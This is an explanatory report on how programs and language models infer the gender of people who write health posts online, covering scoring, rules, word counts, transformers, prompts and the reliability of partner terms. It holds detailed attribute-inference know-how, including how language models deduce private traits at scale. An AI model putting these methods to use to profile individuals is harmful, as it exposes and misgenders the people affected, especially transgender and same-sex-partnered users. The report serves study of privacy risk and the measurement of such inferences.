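# Inferring gender from health posts on social media: how it works, where it fails and whom it harms

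## What does it mean to infer gender from a health post?

Inferring gender from a health post means guessing, usually with a computer program, whether a person is a woman, a man or of another gender from what someone has written online about an illness, a symptom or a treatment. Researchers have built such programs for Twitter since at least 2011. Many now use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The task sounds like one question about one person, and often it isn't. Take an invented post:

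> My sister started new blood pressure tablets last week and now she gets dizzy on the stairs. Her husband wants her to stop taking them. Has anyone else had this?

The question "What gender is this?" has three possible answers here, depending on which person it refers to. The person who feels dizzy is a woman, and the person who wants her off the tablets is a man. The person who wrote the post has a sister but could be of any gender.

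The *author* is the person who wrote the post, the *subject* is the person whose health it describes, and a *mentioned person* is anyone else it refers to, here the husband. Which person's gender matters depends on who will use the inference. A drug-safety researcher wants to know the sister's gender because she takes the tablets, while an advertiser wants to know the author's because the author will see the advertisement.

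In many health posts the author is also the subject, but exceptions are common. *Quality of Life Assessment of Diabetic patients from health-related blogs* (2019) reports that a relative or friend wrote on the patient's behalf in about 25 to 30 percent of threads. People who reply with advice also tend to write about whoever asked for it. The system in *Beyond Social Media Analytics* (2020), which infers the gender of authors, therefore discards advice posts before looking for gender cues, because those cues often refer to the person receiving the advice. Some programs try to infer the subject's gender instead. In *A Computational Approach to Understand Mental Health from Reddit* (2022), Lokala, Srivastava and colleagues set out to find the gender of the person with symptoms, whoever wrote the post.

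Inferring gender from a health post is a form of *attribute inference*, which means using other data to deduce a personal characteristic that someone did not give for that purpose. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) defines the task formally. Each text *t* is paired with the user *u* who wrote it. The program wraps *t* in a fixed instruction and passes it to a language model, which returns a list of pairs (*a*, *v*), each an attribute and a guessed value. A guess is right when *v* equals the true value of *a* for *u*. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses nearly the same notation, lists gender among its example attributes, and defines the attacker's aim as the highest possible accuracy over all users and attributes.

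This notation includes the author but not the subject. Suppose a program processes the post about the dizzy sister and returns "woman". Under the formal definition, that answer is right if the author is a woman and wrong if the author is the sister's brother, regardless of the sister's gender. The drug-safety researcher would have to score the same answer against the sister's gender.

People who test a program can't look up each user's true gender directly. They rely on a *label*, the gender recorded as correct for training or testing, which is sometimes itself a guess. O'Connor, Golder and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age*, reviewed 74 studies of Twitter users and found 24 that had made their own labeled data. In 11 of these, people judged gender by eye from profile pictures, user names or profiles. Another 11 used automatic or partly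 automatic methods, which relied on self-reports, words such as "mother" and "uncle", first names or linked accounts.

### Gender as a by-product

The person who posted about a sister wants to know whether the tablets cause dizziness. The post also reveals the sister's gender, because it is awkward in English to ask about a sister without using "she" and "her". People who write about themselves reveal their own gender in much the same way. Someone who asks whether cramps are normal two months after having a coil fitted, and adds that her husband had to drive her home, reveals her gender while asking about the coil.

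In computer security, this kind of leak is called a *side channel*, a route by which information escapes through something not meant to convey it. The glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, covers attackers who work out a secret from how long a program runs, how much memory it uses or how much power the machine draws. The wording of a health post can reveal the writer's gender in a similar way.

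The analogy with a program whose running time reveals a secret is imperfect. Engineers can often make such a program take the same time whatever the secret is, and it will still do its job. Someone asking about her contraceptive coil can leave out her husband, but nobody can answer the question if she leaves out the coil. Careful editing therefore can't remove every word that reveals gender, because some of those words are the medical content itself.

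Staab and colleagues give an example from outside medicine. In a Reddit-style comment, the writer complains about a commute and mentions always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver. In the same work, language models inferred personal attributes from real Reddit profiles 240 times faster than human labelers and at about a hundredth of the cost. A patient human reader could always have made most of these guesses, but now someone can make them about everybody on a forum.

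People are poor at predicting such leaks. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 adults in the United States short synthetic comments that each revealed one of eight attributes, and asked which attributes a language model could infer. When the attribute was sex, participants flagged it between 42 and 50 percent of the time, while random answers would have flagged the right attribute 40 percent of the time. Only 8 percent of participants flagged the right attribute in all four comments they saw. They were judging text they hadn't written, which may be harder than judging their own. But they also knew that the survey was about privacy, so they were probably more alert than someone asking strangers about a dizzy sister.

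Deleting "I'm a woman" from a health post can still leave enough for a reader to infer the author's gender. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in messages that AI assistants write for their users, with secrets about health, religion and money but not gender. It distinguishes *direct leakage*, where a message states the private fact, from *inferential leakage*, where a reader can work it out. In one example, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The travel coordinator can guess the diagnosis even though the assistant never mentions it. When told to protect privacy, three of the five models tested stated the secret outright in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But a second model that saw only the request and the reply, and was allowed three guesses, still named the secret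 16 to 25 percentage points more often than when the assistant had no secret to leak.

### Gender, sex and the body

This report has so far used "gender" for several things that usually, but not always, go together. The US National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) defines sex as a cluster of bodily traits: genitalia, secondary sex characteristics, gonads, chromosomes and hormones. It defines gender as linking a person's identity, how they express it, and what their society expects of them. *Gender identity* is a person's own sense of who they are. *Sex recorded at birth* is normally based on the appearance of a newborn's external genitals. Neither gender identity nor sex recorded at birth is enough to establish the bodily facts a doctor might ask about decades later, such as whether the patient menstruates, because some sex traits change over a lifetime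 and some people's traits do not all match a single sex.

A post can be evidence of the writer's gender identity, body or sex recorded at birth, but not equally good evidence of all three. "I'm a woman" is a *self-description*, about as good evidence of gender identity as a post can offer. "My period is ten days late" is evidence about a body. Most people who could truthfully write it are women, but some are transgender men or nonbinary people, and many women could not truthfully write it, for instance after menopause. Posts hardly ever state sex recorded at birth, so readers infer it from other details.

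Many Reddit users give their age and sex, or age and gender, with a tag such as "34F". For most of them the tag is the plainest clue of all, but a reader cannot tell whether the "F" refers to sex or gender. The National Academies criticize survey forms that ask a single male-or-female question because they create a similar ambiguity, leaving transgender and intersex respondents unable to tell which of the two to report.

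Whether a health study needs data on gender, sex or specific bodily traits depends on its question. The National Academies recommend that research funded by the US National Institutes of Health collect gender by default. They recommend collecting sex only where bodily traits matter, such as in preventive screening or research on anatomical and physiological processes, and collecting gender alongside it. A study of whether doctors take patients' pain seriously needs data on gender, because that is mostly what the doctor responds to. Researchers studying a contraceptive coil need to know who has one, and the words "I had a coil fitted" are enough. If they infer "woman" from those words and then infer anatomy from "woman", they introduce two chances of error without gaining any information.

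### Who wants to know, and why

Knowing a person's gender can be medically useful because symptoms and drug effects can differ between women and men. O'Connor and colleagues give the example of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, which tends to present differently in women and men. *Sex-Related Safety Signals of Sotorasib in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* cites international analyses in which women have 1.5 to 2 times men's risk of an adverse drug reaction. It lists biological causes, including hormones and the activity of enzymes that break drugs down, and social causes, including that women more often take several medicines at once and tend to report reactions more often.

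Differences in willingness to post matter to anyone who counts complaints online. If women are more willing than men to post about side effects, then seeing more posts by women doesn't by itself show that women have more side effects.

Official reporting systems usually record the patient's sex. Aslam, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Sex Differences in Adverse Events Reported on Opioid Drugs*, could therefore compare women's and men's reactions to opioid painkillers directly from reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, to help doctors choose safer opioids for women. O'Connor and colleagues note that Twitter's data feed gave researchers no demographic information except location, and only when the user had switched it on. Researchers also can't assume an even split between men and women, because one estimate cited by O'Connor and colleagues put Twitter's users at 68.5 percent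 male in January 2021. Without some idea of who wrote the posts, researchers can't tell whether a drug affects more men or the platform simply has more male users.

Companies infer gender for other reasons, such as targeting ads. Underwood (2012), in *gender targeting for promoted products*, told advertisers that Twitter would let them target women or men, a feature marketers had often requested. Twitter did not ask users for their gender, so it inferred it from public signals such as profile names and the accounts a user followed. Underwood's example was a cosmetics brand that wanted to reach women without bothering men. Twitter, now X, has continued the practice. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025), in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, quote X's explanation that a user who has not specified a gender gets one "based on your profile and activity". These systems use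 whole accounts rather than health posts in particular, but health posts are part of a user's activity.

### How to score a guess

Suppose a program sorts 100 health posts by the gender of the author, and suppose the labels are good because the authors stated their gender in a survey. The program may answer "woman", "man" or "unknown". These are invented counts:

| Label | Answer "woman" | Answer "man" | Answer "unknown" | Total |
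|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 42 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| Man | 8 | 24 | 8 | 40 |

*Precision* is the share of a program's positive answers that are right. The program answered "woman" 50 times and was right 42 times, so its precision for women is 42/50, or 0.84. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the program finds. It found 42 of the 60 women, so its recall for women is 0.70. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.76 here. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a program cannot have a high F1 if either one is low. For men, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.69, and a single figure for the whole program would hide this gap between women and men.

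The "unknown" column counts *abstentions*, the 20 posts for which the program answered "unknown" instead of guessing. If it answered "woman" for all 20 instead, it would get 12 right and 8 wrong. Precision for women would drop to 0.77, recall would rise to 0.90, and F1 would rise from 0.76 to 0.83. F1 for men would not change. The program would improve by the usual measure, but the number of people it *misgendered*, meaning assigned a gender that is not theirs, would rise from 14 to 22.

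F1 rewards guessing, and whether that is acceptable depends on the use. A researcher who wants a rough proportion across a million posts might accept it if the errors are roughly balanced. Someone who acts on individual answers should care more about the 22.

A program can also seem more accurate than it is if it skips the hard cases. Underwood wrote that Twitter's predictions were more than 90 percent accurate, as judged by human testers, and that Twitter made no prediction when it could not predict gender reliably. That policy was sensible, but Underwood did not say how many users got no prediction, and a program that answers only the easy cases can reach 90 percent even if it would do poorly on the rest. In the table above, the program is right in 66 of the 80 cases it answers, or 83 percent, but in only 66 percent of all cases.

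Developers can let a language model abstain by adding a line to its instructions. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a system that infers attributes such as age, income and occupation from a person's texts, tells the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts do not support an inference and not to guess from stereotypes. It allows indirect clues only when they are concrete and "attributable to the user", which would rule out the detail about the sister in the invented post.

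The table has no row for nonbinary authors, and every study in O'Connor and colleagues' review likewise treated gender as either male or female. A program built this way misclassifies a nonbinary author unless it returns "unknown".

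## How does a program get from words to a gender?

Programs that infer gender from health posts have used hand-written rules, word counts, combinations of several classifiers and, most recently, transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Researchers still write rules for the plainest clues. For the rest, recent health studies tend to turn to language models. Here is an invented post to run through all four methods:

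> Third week on Ozempic and I still feel sick every morning. My wife thinks I should stop. My doctor says to give it another month, but she isn't the one throwing up.

Ozempic is a diabetes drug that many people also take to lose weight. This post's author is also its subject, and the post mentions two other people, the wife and the doctor. It contains no self-description, and its only relational cue is "my wife", which makes a male author likely but not certain.

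### Hand-written rules

The simplest rule looks for an age-and-gender tag such as "34F". It needs only a *regular expression*, a pattern that matches a set of character strings, here two digits next to an "F" or an "M". It is harder to tell whom the tag describes, because people also tag their partners and relatives. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender*, a study of a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behavior, accepts a tag only if it appears near a first-person singular pronoun such as "I". That rule found the author's age and gender in 15.6 percent of posts.

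Hand-written patterns can find a gender far more often on a forum for medical questions. *AskDoc* (2025) also used such patterns, and 91.3 percent of the posts it analyzed gave a gender. People asking strangers for a diagnosis have a good reason to state their age and sex first. *AskDoc* reports 97.6 percent accuracy for gender on a random sample of 100 posts, which is a little odd because marking 100 posts right or wrong can only give a whole-number percentage. The example post has no tag, so a rule of this kind returns "unknown".

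*Beyond Social Media Analytics* describes a more ambitious set of rules, which use the way a post is narrated. The system was built on two general health forums, patient.info and HealingWell, and its developer later applied it to ten prostate cancer support groups. It works in this order:

1. Replace each "he", "she" or "her" with the noun it most probably refers to. In the example, "she" becomes "doctor".
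2. Find the most prominent person in the post. If it is "I", the post describes the author's own experience. If it is a relative or friend, the post describes someone else's. If it is "you", the post is advice, and the program drops it.
3. In a post about the author's own experience, look for a direct mention of gender, such as "a man" or "a widow", close to the word "I". Look also for a relationship that implies the author's gender, such as "my wife".
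4. In a post about someone else, take the subject's gender from the relationship, so that "my son" gives "male". If the word is neutral, such as "friend", use the pronouns that step 1 matched to it.
5. Separately, look for medical terms that usually apply to one sex, such as "pregnant" or "prostate cancer".
6. Add up the suggestions from all of a user's posts. A suggestion from the narration counts 2 and one from a medical term counts 1. The gender with the highest total goes on every post by that user.

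In the example, first-person words appear four times, the doctor twice (once as "she") and the wife once, so the program treats the post as the author's own experience. It finds no direct mention of gender, but "my wife" adds 2 to the total for "male". If this user has written nothing else, the program classifies them as "male".

Step 3 removes some false matches by requiring "a man" to appear near "I". This would reject "A man in the waiting room fainted", but probably not "I saw a man faint". Steps 4 and 6 together store the patient's gender under the name of whoever wrote the post, so if a woman posts only about her husband's illness, her account is labelled "male".

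To test the rules, domain experts read the posts of 300 users and recorded each user's gender where they could find it:

| | Women | Men | No gender found by the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 109 | 35 | 156 |
| Precision of the rules | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recall of the rules | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The program usually marked the men it missed as "unknown", which is a milder error than calling them women. Its recall of 0.77 for men is a rough figure because the test included only 35 men, of whom it found about 27. The filter in step 2 was weaker than the rest. In a separate test on 500 posts, it caught 81 percent of the advice, and most of what it missed was advice mixed with the writer's own story. The rules assigned a gender to 56 percent of the 79,829 users in the full collection, each of whom had at least five posts.

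Researchers still use rules like these. *Differentiating Radiotherapy-Specific Distress From General Cancer Distress* searched Reddit posts for phrases such as "as a woman" and recorded "not identifiable" when it found none. Two researchers checked 986 posts by hand. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the program was 0.78 for gender and 0.89 for type of cancer. Rules need little computing power, and anyone can trace a label back to the phrase that produced it. But rules only catch phrasings that somebody thought of in advance.

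### Counting words

In *Age and Gender Prediction on Health Forum Data* (2016), Shrestha, Bethard and colleagues let a program find most of the clues itself. They collected posts by 84,518 users of DailyStrength, a site with hundreds of support groups, and took each user's age and gender from the profile page. About 83 percent of the users were women. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had built such a system entirely from medical forum posts before.

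The program turns everything a user has written into counts of *n-grams*, which are runs of one, two or three neighboring words. The example post contains "wife", "my wife" and "my wife thinks". The program also counts runs of three characters, which pick up abbreviations and spelling habits and so carry some information about style. A method called *logistic regression* then combines the counts:

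*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Each *x* is the count of one n-gram, and each *w* is a weight the program learns from users labelled with a gender. A positive weight raises the probability that the author is a woman, and a negative one lowers it. The starting value *b* is the same for every user.

That starting value matters a lot on a site where most users are women. Based on the 83 percent figure alone, *b* would be about 1.58, which gives P(woman) = 0.83 before the program counts any words. Suppose the example post had left out the sentence about the wife, and the remaining n-grams added up to 0.3 (an invented figure). Then *s* would be 1.88 and P(woman) would be 0.87. That result looks confident, but 1.58 of the 1.88 comes from the site's share of women rather than the words in the post. If the program had been trained on equal numbers of women and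 men, *b* would be near 0 and the same words would give 0.57.

Shrestha and colleagues sorted family terms into three groups. "My husband" and "hubby" point to a woman, "my wife" and "girlfriend" point to a man, and "my mother" points to neither. When an author uses a term that points to one gender, the program relies on that term alone and ignores the n-grams. With the wife back in the example post, the program therefore labels its author "man".

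| Test | Always guess the larger group | N-grams only | N-grams and family terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 82.87% | 88.29% | 88.41% |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 50.00% | – | 80.96% |

The family terms added 0.12 percentage points, or about 20 more correct answers among nearly 17,000 test users. Few authors used them, and the n-grams already included phrases such as "my wife". The second row is better evidence that words carry information about gender, because the program can't raise its accuracy there by favoring the larger group. The first row is closer to what a researcher would get on DailyStrength. Since only 17 percent of those users were men, the program could be 88 percent accurate and still misclassify a large share of the men.

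Shrestha and colleagues also tried using the groups in which a user had posted, and fragments of user names such as "princess" and "mom". Neither gave good results in development, so they left both out. But the words in the posts still reflected their topics. The terms most typical of women included "ovulation" and "c-section", partly because the pregnancy groups were almost entirely female, while men wrote more about finance and video games. A program that has learned such differences will have fewer clues to use in a post about nausea on Ozempic.

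Tutubalina and Nikolenko, in *Demographic Prediction Based on User Reviews about Medications*, made more deliberate use of medical content in 2017. They worked with drug reviews from WebMD and AskaPatient and gave every word a score for how strongly it goes with one gender. Their formula subtracts one measure of association from another, and for women it simplifies to:

score(*w*) = log [ P(*w* | women) / P(*w* | men) ]

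If a word is four times as common in women's reviews as in men's, its score is log 4, or about 1.4. A word that women and men use equally often scores 0. The program averages these scores over a review and also uses other features, such as side effects and the class of drug. It records Prozac, for instance, as both an antidepressant and a drug that acts on the nervous system. If women take a class of drug more often than men do, the name of a drug in that class is evidence about the reviewer's gender.

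### Adding the profile

On Twitter, a program could also use the user's name and profile. In 2021, researchers studying the misuse of prescription drugs built a pipeline with a separate classifier for each kind of evidence. They trained and tested it on 67,181 ordinary Twitter users whose gender earlier projects had recorded:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Profile colors | about 66% |
| Screen name | 73.4% |
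| Profile description | 77.5% |
| Name | 80.2% |
| Text of tweets | 88.6% |
| Name, screen name and description together | 90.0% |
| The two rows above, combined | 94.4% |

Each figure covers only the users for whom that evidence existed. The 90.0 percent figure came from M3, a neural network that other researchers had already released. M3 can also process profile pictures, but the pipeline did not use them. The classifier for tweets was a *support vector machine*, which places the boundary between two groups where it leaves the widest gap on either side.

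The researchers combined the two by training another support vector machine whose only inputs were the scores from M3 and from the tweet classifier. Suppose the user who posted about Ozempic is named "Alex" and has a profile that mentions two dogs. M3 might put the probability that Alex is a man at 0.55, while the tweet classifier might put it at 0.85 because the tweets mention a wife. The final classifier has learned how much weight to give each score and would probably label Alex a man. Combining the scores helps because the two classifiers fail on different people. M3 alone is wrong for 10 users in 100, and the combination is wrong for between 5 and 6.

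The researchers added classifiers that scored the name, the description and the profile colors separately, but accuracy stayed about the same, presumably because M3 had already used the first two and profile colors are a weak predictor of gender. A version without M3, built from four simpler classifiers, still reached 92.4 percent accuracy.

The researchers then applied the pipeline to 176,683 people who had tweeted about misusing prescription drugs. They could check its accuracy only on the 413 whose gender was public on a linked Facebook profile. Accuracy was again 94.4 percent, while most of the simpler classifiers did worse on these users than on ordinary ones. People who link their accounts probably use their real names more often than others do, which would make them easier to classify.

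This approach depends rather little on the health post itself. The tweet classifier was trained on users with at least 100 tweets each, so one complaint about nausea would hardly change its score, whereas a first name might decide the result. But names are of little use on many health forums. *Beyond Social Media Analytics* rejected them as evidence because members of support groups tend to use nicknames.

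Language models can now do the same job without a separate classifier for each part of the profile. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 progressively more of a user's profile on X and asked for age, gender and race. GPT-5 did better than every other model tested, and names alone gave it strong cues to gender.

### From a whole post to one answer

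Word counts discard most of a text's word order. "My wife gave me her tablets" and "I gave my wife her tablets" contain nearly the same words, but a different person receives the tablets. Tutubalina and Nikolenko also tried neural networks, which represent each word as a *vector*, a list of numbers (200 in this case) that is similar for words with similar uses. One of their networks slides a small window along the review and calculates a set of features at each position. It then keeps only the highest value of each feature, a step called *pooling*, which reduces a review of any length to one list of fixed size. However, a word's starting vector is the same wherever the word appears, so "cold" starts with the same numbers in "I caught a cold" and "my hands are cold".

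A transformer recalculates the vectors in context. It first splits the post into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector. It then passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, the main operation mixes information between tokens:

new vector for token *i* = *a*ᵢ₁*v*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are versions of the current vectors of all *n* tokens. The weights *a* add up to 1, and the network calculates them from how well each pair of tokens matches. In the Ozempic post, the network can add a lot of information from "doctor" to the vector for "she", and information from "my" to the vector for "wife". After many layers, each vector reflects much of the post.

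The program still needs a single vector for the whole post. It can average the vectors of all the tokens, or it can use the vector of a marker placed at the beginning of the text, which has been collecting information from every other token along the way. A final layer turns this one vector into a score for each possible answer, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

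P(man) = e^(*s*ₘ) / (e^(*s*ₘ) + e^(*s*_w))

If the score for "man" is 2.1 and the score for "woman" is 0.4 (again invented), P(man) is 0.85.

Developers usually take a transformer already trained on a large amount of general text and *fine-tune* it, which means they continue training it on labeled examples until its answers match the labels. The Twitter pipeline did this for profile descriptions, and two passes through the training data worked best. The fine-tuned model scored 77.5 percent, a useful but fairly modest gain from context of about 6 points over a word-count classifier and an older kind of neural network on the same descriptions.

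When a program has only two possible answers, their probabilities always add up to 1. A post with no clue to its writer's gender might come out at 0.52 and 0.48, and the program will still return a gender unless its developers let it abstain. They can add "unknown" as a third answer and train the program on examples of it, or they can discard any answer whose probability is below a threshold such as 0.9.

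Some recent studies still use older tools. *Using Natural Language Processing Methods to Build the Hypersexuality in Bipolar Reddit* (2025) identified the gender of 675 users from tags such as "28f" in their post titles and used older pretrained models for the others. The paper acknowledged that language models were more advanced, but said the older models were the only publicly available ones for inferring such traits on Reddit. That was a weak reason even in 2025, because a general language model can do the task without special training for Reddit.

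### Asking a language model

A prompted language model is also a transformer, but its last step scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation of the text, rather than scoring two genders. The researcher combines an instruction and the post into one text, and the model continues it with a word such as "female". Researchers don't have to collect labeled posts to train the model, but they still need some to check its answers. They now use the wording of the instruction to specify much of what they used to specify with rules and training labels.

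Some prompts don't allow "unknown" as an answer. For *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a scientist's first name was more common for a male or a female, and told it to answer with one of those two words. The answer was right for 80 of the 81 scientists whose pronouns the researchers could find on their homepages. Forcing a choice caused few errors there because most first names are used mainly for one gender. The same instruction would produce a gender for every health post, including the many that don't clearly indicate one.

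Babinski, Karley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inflammatory Bowel Disease Discourse on Reddit Throughout the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify 53,333 posts from three forums for people with bowel disease. The prompt asked for sentiment, topic, any mention of COVID-19, and the poster's gender and age "if they included it in the post". They instructed the model to answer "Null" if it found no such information. It identified 1,509 men and 1,502 women, so it gave no gender in the great majority of cases.

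On a small sample of 71 posts, the model and two human raters agreed almost perfectly about gender, with a kappa of 0.91. The researchers sent disagreements back to the human raters for a second scoring, which may have raised the figure. The instruction leaves unclear whether an author who mentions a wife has "included" his gender, so both "male" and "Null" would be defensible answers for the Ozempic post.

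Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, allowed inference more openly. They were studying political bias in how language models recommend posts, not health, and needed the gender of 279 Twitter users. Their prompt let the models rely on "explicit or strongly implied evidence" or answer "unknown", and included the instruction "Do not guess." They sent each user's profile text and up to 20 posts to two small models and kept a label only if both agreed. If not, they added 15 posts and tried again, for up to three rounds.

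This procedure gave a gender for 86 percent of the users, a high share for a prompt that forbids guessing, partly because the models had many posts and usually a profile to work from. "Strongly implied" is also a loose standard, which "my wife" would probably meet. Agreement between two models gives limited protection against errors, because both were trained on similar text and may both assume that a user with a wife is a man. Pagan and colleagues did not check the labels against the users' own statements, and they describe their findings on gender as exploratory.

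Rating gender on a scale can record doubt without discarding a weak clue. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) uses a prompt to have a model rate a patient's gender from 1 for "female" to 7 for "male", with 4 for "uncertain". The model is given facts such as occupation and marital status instead of a post. A researcher could use the same scale for posts and decide afterwards whether to count a 6 as male.

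The strictest of these prompts is from *AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, to extract side effects from Reddit posts about Ozempic and related drugs. The model may record a poster's sex only when posters state it explicitly about themselves, as in "52F" or "as a woman". Under the prompt's rules, sex is "never inferred from 'my husband', pregnancy or menopause". The possible answers are "female", "male", "other" and an empty value, and the model must give the number of the sentence that supports its answer so that a person can check it.

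Under these instructions, the model should record that the example's author felt sick and leave the sex empty. (In practice, the system would have dropped this post first, because it excludes posts with 40 or fewer distinct content words.) Xue and colleagues tested the model on 200 Reddit posts, 41 of which stated a sex or gender. It produced no false positives, and its recall was 0.98. This is an excellent result, but the task was easier than the one earlier systems attempted, because the model only had to find a stated sex or gender rather than infer an unstated one.

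The drawback is that most posts get no gender label. Of the 163,135 Reddit posts from which the system extracted a side effect or a reason for taking the drug, only 11,993 (about 7 percent) included a stated sex or gender. Xue and colleagues collected no account names, and the model processes each post on its own. If an author wrote "52F" last month but left it out today, the system therefore counts their gender as unknown in today's post, whereas the method in *Beyond Social Media Analytics* would have carried it over from the earlier one.

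## How far can a mention of a husband, wife or mother be trusted?

A program can usually guess an author's gender correctly from "my husband" or "my wife", although its accuracy depends on how many women and men use the forum. "My mother" is almost useless for this purpose. The systems described so far treat mentions of partners differently. In Shrestha and colleagues' program, "my wife" overrides every other word in a user's posts, while Xue and colleagues instruct their model never to infer sex from "my husband".

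### Partners and parents

"My wife" directly gives only the wife's gender. To infer the author's gender, a program has to assume that people with wives are men. That is true of most people with wives, but it is a generalization about couples rather than something the author has stated. "My mother", "my sister", "my son" and "my aunt" also give only the relative's gender, and no similar generalization helps, because people of any gender can have these relatives.

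A program that counts words may still learn to treat "mom" as a sign that the writer is a woman. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012) compared the words of 14,464 Twitter users in the United States during the first half of 2011. Most of the family words that women and men used at different rates were more common among women, including "mom", "dad", "sister", "daughter" and "husband", though "wife" was more common among men. Apparently, a larger share of women than of men mentioned their families at all. But a statistical test on 9.2 million tweets can detect quite small differences, and many men tweet about their mothers too, so one post that begins "My mother thinks I should see a doctor" should hardly change a guess about the writer's gender.

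The words next to the noun matter as well. *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms* (2010) lists the most distinctive words in Twitter users' descriptions of themselves. "Wife" is among the top ten for women and "husband" is at the top of the list for men, the reverse of what "my wife" and "my husband" suggest. People who put "wife" in a profile are usually describing themselves. A program that ignores the word "my" would therefore learn to associate "wife" with women if trained on profiles, but with men if trained on posts.

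A word like "husband" can also refer to somebody else's partner. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, analyzed Facebook messages from 75,000 volunteers. "My wife" and "my girlfriend" were strong signs of a male author, but "my husband" was no better a sign of a female author than "husband" alone, partly because women also wrote about "her husband". Mentions of "her husband" still help a program guess the author's gender, but they don't show whom the author married. A rule meant to find the author's own partner has to require "my", so it will miss people who write "hubby" or "the husband".

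### How often the guess is right

Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011), in *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, counted how many women and men on Twitter used four phrases that mention a partner. They took equal numbers of women and men, so a difference in the counts could not come from one gender being more numerous. Women made up 93 percent of the users who wrote "my husband" at least once and 90 percent of those who wrote "my boyfriend". Men made up 87 percent of those who wrote "my wife" but only 73 percent of those who wrote "my girlfriend".

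The tweets date from November 2009 to February 2010, when same-sex couples could marry in only a few US states. They have been able to marry in every state since 2015. More men can now truthfully write "my husband", so 93 percent is probably too high for posts written today.

Errors in identifying users' gender push the figures the other way. Herdağdelen and Baroni had no record of gender and guessed it from first names, using lists of popular American names. If those guesses were wrong for 5 percent of users, and 98 percent of the people who wrote "my husband" were really women, only about 93 percent would be counted as women. Ambiguous names probably cause few of these errors. In Bamman and colleagues' Twitter data, which also relied on first names, 95 percent of users had a name that belonged to one gender at least 85 percent of the time. Users who give a false name are harder to allow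 for.

Herdağdelen and Baroni made the counts to check the names. They assumed that mostly women write "my husband", and since most of the users who wrote it had women's names, they concluded that the names were a reasonable guide to gender. Using the same counts to show that "my husband" indicates a woman reverses that argument by assuming the names are right. Both conclusions are plausible, but the counts don't show how much of the remaining 7 percent comes from wrong names and how much from men with husbands.

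There are at least three other sources of error:

- **Same-sex couples.** A man with a husband and a woman with a wife will both get the wrong label.
- **"Girlfriend" meaning a friend.** Some women call their female friends girlfriends, which is probably the main reason this phrase did worst.
- **Quoted speech.** Someone who writes that a man in the waiting room kept shouting "my wife can't breathe" has used the words "my wife" without having one.

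A better language model can reduce the last two kinds of error. It can detect quotation marks, and it can often identify the girlfriends in "me and my girlfriends went out for lunch" as friends. It helps much less with same-sex couples, because that error comes from assuming that anyone who writes "my husband" is a woman, not from misreading the phrase. These errors therefore fall mainly on gay, lesbian and bisexual authors.

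Reading more posts by the same person doesn't necessarily help either, because the program can count the same piece of evidence many times. The scoring in *Beyond Social Media Analytics* adds 2 points for "female" for each post about the author's own experience that mentions a husband. A gay man who mentions his husband in ten such posts gets 20 points for the wrong gender, even though all ten mentions are evidence of the same fact.

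### The same phrase on different forums

On a forum used mostly by men, even a small share of men with husbands can add up to a lot of people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, takes this into account. It is simplest with odds, the probability that the author is a woman divided by the probability that the author is a man:

odds after reading the phrase = odds before × P(phrase | woman) / P(phrase | man)

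The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more likely a woman is than a man to write the phrase. Because Herdağdelen and Baroni's sample had equal numbers of women and men, the ratio for "my husband" is 93/7, or about 13.

On a forum where 20 percent of the authors are women, the odds that an author is a woman are 20/80, or 0.25. If the author writes "my husband", the odds rise to 0.25 × 13.3, or about 3.3, which is a probability of 77 percent. Suppose the forum has 2,000 women and 8,000 men, and that 13.3 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men write "my husband". The phrase then comes from 266 women and 80 men, so a program that labels all of them "woman" because of it is wrong about nearly a quarter.

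"My girlfriend" is much weaker evidence. Its likelihood ratio in favor of a man is 73/27, or about 2.7. On a forum where 70 percent of the authors are women, the phrase raises the odds that the author is a man from 30/70, or 0.43, to 1.16, which is a probability of only about 54 percent.

| Phrase | Gender it suggests | Likelihood ratio | Chance the guess is right, forum with 20% women | Chance the guess is right, forum with 70% women |
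|---|---|---|---|---|
| "my husband" | woman | 13.3 | 77% | 97% |
| "my boyfriend" | woman | 9.0 | 69% | 95% |
| "my wife" | man | 6.7 | 96% | 74% |
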